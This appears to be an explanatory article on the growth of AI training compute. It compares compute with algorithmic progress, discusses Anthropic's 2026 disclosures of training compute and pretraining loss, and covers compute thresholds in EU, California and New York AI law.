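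The overview of the research chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that "the computing power behind these models has grown roughly 3.3 times per year", which could be mistaken for the growth rate of training compute. The chapter's highlights make clear that the figure refers to global chip capacity, which had reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Stanford HAI reports that the training compute of notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude but gives no yearly rate.

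The seven-month figure is also becoming outdated because it uses chip data from January 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months since 2024. According to Epoch AI, it was growing about sixfold a year in 2023.

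The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months.

Training compute can grow faster than the world's chip capacity for a while, because a developer can use a larger share of the chips or train for longer. Developers have room to increase their share, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only about 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But if the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year while capacity grows 2.6-fold, and training takes no longer than before, the largest run will use almost twice as large a share of that capacity each year. Both rates can't continue indefinitely.

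## What the chart does and does not show about AI progress

People often cite the chart to argue that AI will keep advancing quickly. They reason that models perform better when trained with more compute, and that training compute has grown exponentially, at a faster rate since 2010.

Veronika Samborska wrote in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* that much of the recent improvement in AI came from making existing kinds of systems larger, although many researchers had expected capable AI to need a long series of scientific breakthroughs. Henshall (2023) used similar data in TIME magazine's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. He described progress as the predictable result of three inputs (compute, data and algorithms) and reported that experts expected it to stay very fast for at least the next few years.

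That forecast was right. Anthropic's released models rose from 130 in 2024 to 179 in late 2026 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. But a correct forecast does not prove that compute was the main cause of the improvement, and the chart shows only that this one input grew.

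### From compute to capability

The chart doesn't measure capability, so evidence that compute improves models has to come from comparing models' performance. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Henshall that most people expected diminishing returns from larger models until around 2010, when researchers realised they could keep making gains by scaling up.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that visible improvements keep requiring exponentially more compute. If each improvement of a certain size takes ten times as much compute as the one before, a model one gridline higher on the chart, with a thousand times the compute, would be three such improvements ahead, not a thousand times better. Exponential growth in compute can therefore accompany steady, unspectacular gains in performance, so the slope of the chart does not measure the speed of AI progress.

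### What further growth depends on

Larger training runs need more money, chips and electricity. Sevilla expected companies to keep raising their spending until extra compute improved performance only slightly. After that, training compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper. If it then doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would take about 20 years to rise by one gridline on the chart instead of about five.

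Spending has not levelled off yet. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Chip supply may become the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects that within a few years, leading developers could use so much of the world's computing capacity that their growth would depend much more directly on total chip production. Further scaling would then require the whole industry to build faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion.

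### Compute versus know-how

Developers can also get better models from the same compute by improving model designs, training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and Bachler and co-authors call it "know-how". They argue that forecasts depend on how much of the recent progress came from each source.

Compute has physical and political limits. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, and new factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build. Governments can restrict chip exports, and local communities can oppose data centres. If extra compute produced most of the recent progress, these limits could slow future progress. If know-how produced most of it, capabilities could keep rising quickly and leave governments little time to react. Bachler and co-authors compare this distinction to the Industrial Revolution, when growth from longer working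 hours would soon have run out, but growth from better machines had far fewer limits.

These limits also affect know-how, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Even so, Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. A chip shortage would therefore hold back know-how too, though probably less than it would hold back the size of training runs.

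Forecasters often combine the two sources into "effective compute", the amount of compute that would have been needed to get the same performance with older methods:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in efficiency

The chart shows the growth in training compute but not the gains in algorithmic efficiency, which have to be estimated from other research, and those estimates differ widely. Forethought uses Epoch AI estimates in which training compute rises fourfold a year and better algorithms reduce the compute needed by two-thirds a year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for log 3 / log 12, or 44%, of that growth, which Forethought gives as about 40%.

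### How fast algorithms have improved

The threefold estimate is close to a result in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

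A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on the models that used compute most efficiently and includes improvements made after pre-training, which Ho and colleagues did not study. It also measures how little compute developers need to match an existing capability. Such developers can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

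The choice between these estimates could change whether compute or know-how appears to contribute more. If the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, algorithms account for 41% of the growth in effective compute. With MIRI's range, the share would be 63% to 72%, but that range is a catch-up rate, which probably overstates progress at the frontier.

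In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to separate the effects of data from those of model design. They collected a public training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, better data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain and model changes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

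Patel and Han found that the two gains were mostly independent. Their product is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would halve every 13 months, near the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range.

The experiment was tiny by current standards. Its largest runs used only slightly more compute than the original Transformer of 2017, and about one thirty-thousandth as much as GPT-3. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have spare capacity for poor text. They also think many model changes were valuable mainly because they prevented failures and saved memory, which made much larger runs possible. A test on small models would miss most of that benefit, so the result does not show that data contributed more than model design in frontier models.

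Other algorithmic gains also grow with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older type of language network it replaced, increases with more compute, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design improves efficiency by only 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Progress from such a design doesn't divide neatly into a share from compute and a share from know-how, because the value of the know-how depends on the amount of compute.

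### Anthropic's statements of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic gave rare information about the compute used to train its models. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The compute figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, according to backslashN, a user of the online forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

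In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of Claude models since 2023. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. As 机器之心 reports, he argued that algorithms had improved so fast that total training compute was now a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single training run.

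Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. The chart leaves out the experiments, so a company's total use of compute can rise steeply even if its new models appear barely higher on the chart than its earlier ones.

McCandlish's figure is well below a simple extension of the chart's trend. If training compute had doubled every six months from GPT-3's level in mid-2020, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, at least 13 times as much as most of the new Claude models used. On the chart, a factor of 13 covers a little over a third of the distance between two gridlines.

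This gap does not show that the trend has ended. GPT-3 was among the largest models of its time, so a line that starts from it lies above the general trend for notable models. "Most" also does not rule out larger models. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guessed that the company's next large model would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. That would put it much closer to the extended line.

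A comparison with Grok 4, from July 2025, is more informative. Any model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was more capable than Grok 4, and at least one Claude model advanced it with less than a fifth of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Even if that estimate were three times too high, the Claude model would still have used less than Grok 4. A higher dot on the chart therefore does not necessarily represent a more capable model, especially when the two models come from different companies or years. McCandlish's statement does not show how much better the same Claude model would have been with ten times the compute.

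### The call to publish training compute

McCandlish gave an upper limit for an unnamed group of models, which is not enough to plot any of them on the chart. Bachler and co-authors want companies to publish a figure for each model. They note that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more transparency, and that companies could do so immediately because they already have the figures. Ritchie adds that companies need these figures for reporting to regulators.

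In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithmic measure of loss that OpenAI used had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs or better methods could explain the change. If researchers knew how much compute OpenAI used to train each model, they could check whether the runs had grown enough to account for the faster decline.

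Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, objected that companies' figures would be inconsistent because they count FLOP in different ways. Lacker added that a FLOP on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, is not worth the same as one on the newer NVL72 system. The objection is partly correct, because companies can choose among several counting conventions.

The best reply is that companies can state their method along with the total. If they name the number format and the training stages they included, others can correct for most differences in counting. A chip's speed does not affect the count. The remaining inconsistencies would usually be much smaller than the errors in Epoch AI's weakest estimates, and any figure would help for the many models that have none.

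Publishing training compute would still not reveal how much compute companies use for experiments. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing these allocations and includes a first set of the company's own figures. Such reports would complement the totals for individual models by showing how much compute goes into producing know-how.

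### Compute thresholds in law

Several AI laws use training compute to determine which models need closer oversight. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of users.

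California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also set a minimum compute cost of $100 million, but it covered some cheaper models trained on a frontier model's outputs. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

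These laws do not all count the same operations. The introduction to the EU act includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the Californian definition does not mention, so a model could have a higher total under the EU act than under California's law.

The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. A developer can calculate the compute for a planned run before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The threshold also doesn't affect universities and small companies, which can't afford runs of that size. Benchmark scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available later and depend on which tests regulators choose.

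Anthropic's figures strengthen the case against using 10²⁶ FLOP as the only threshold, because some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below it. In California, a company that has trained one model above the threshold must still meet the company-wide duties, but its smaller models do not need the reports required for frontier models. If a developer stayed at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, as Kaplan thinks possible, the law would not cover it.

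According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. This would cover more models, but as algorithms improve, capable models would increasingly fall below it too. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress. At the rates MIRI estimates, it offsets only seven to ten months. A fixed threshold would need regular revision or, as in the EU, a second way to cover capable models that fall below it.

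The same problem affects proposals for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worried that dangerous models might soon need so little compute that developers could train them on unmonitored clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and a more capable one would take more.
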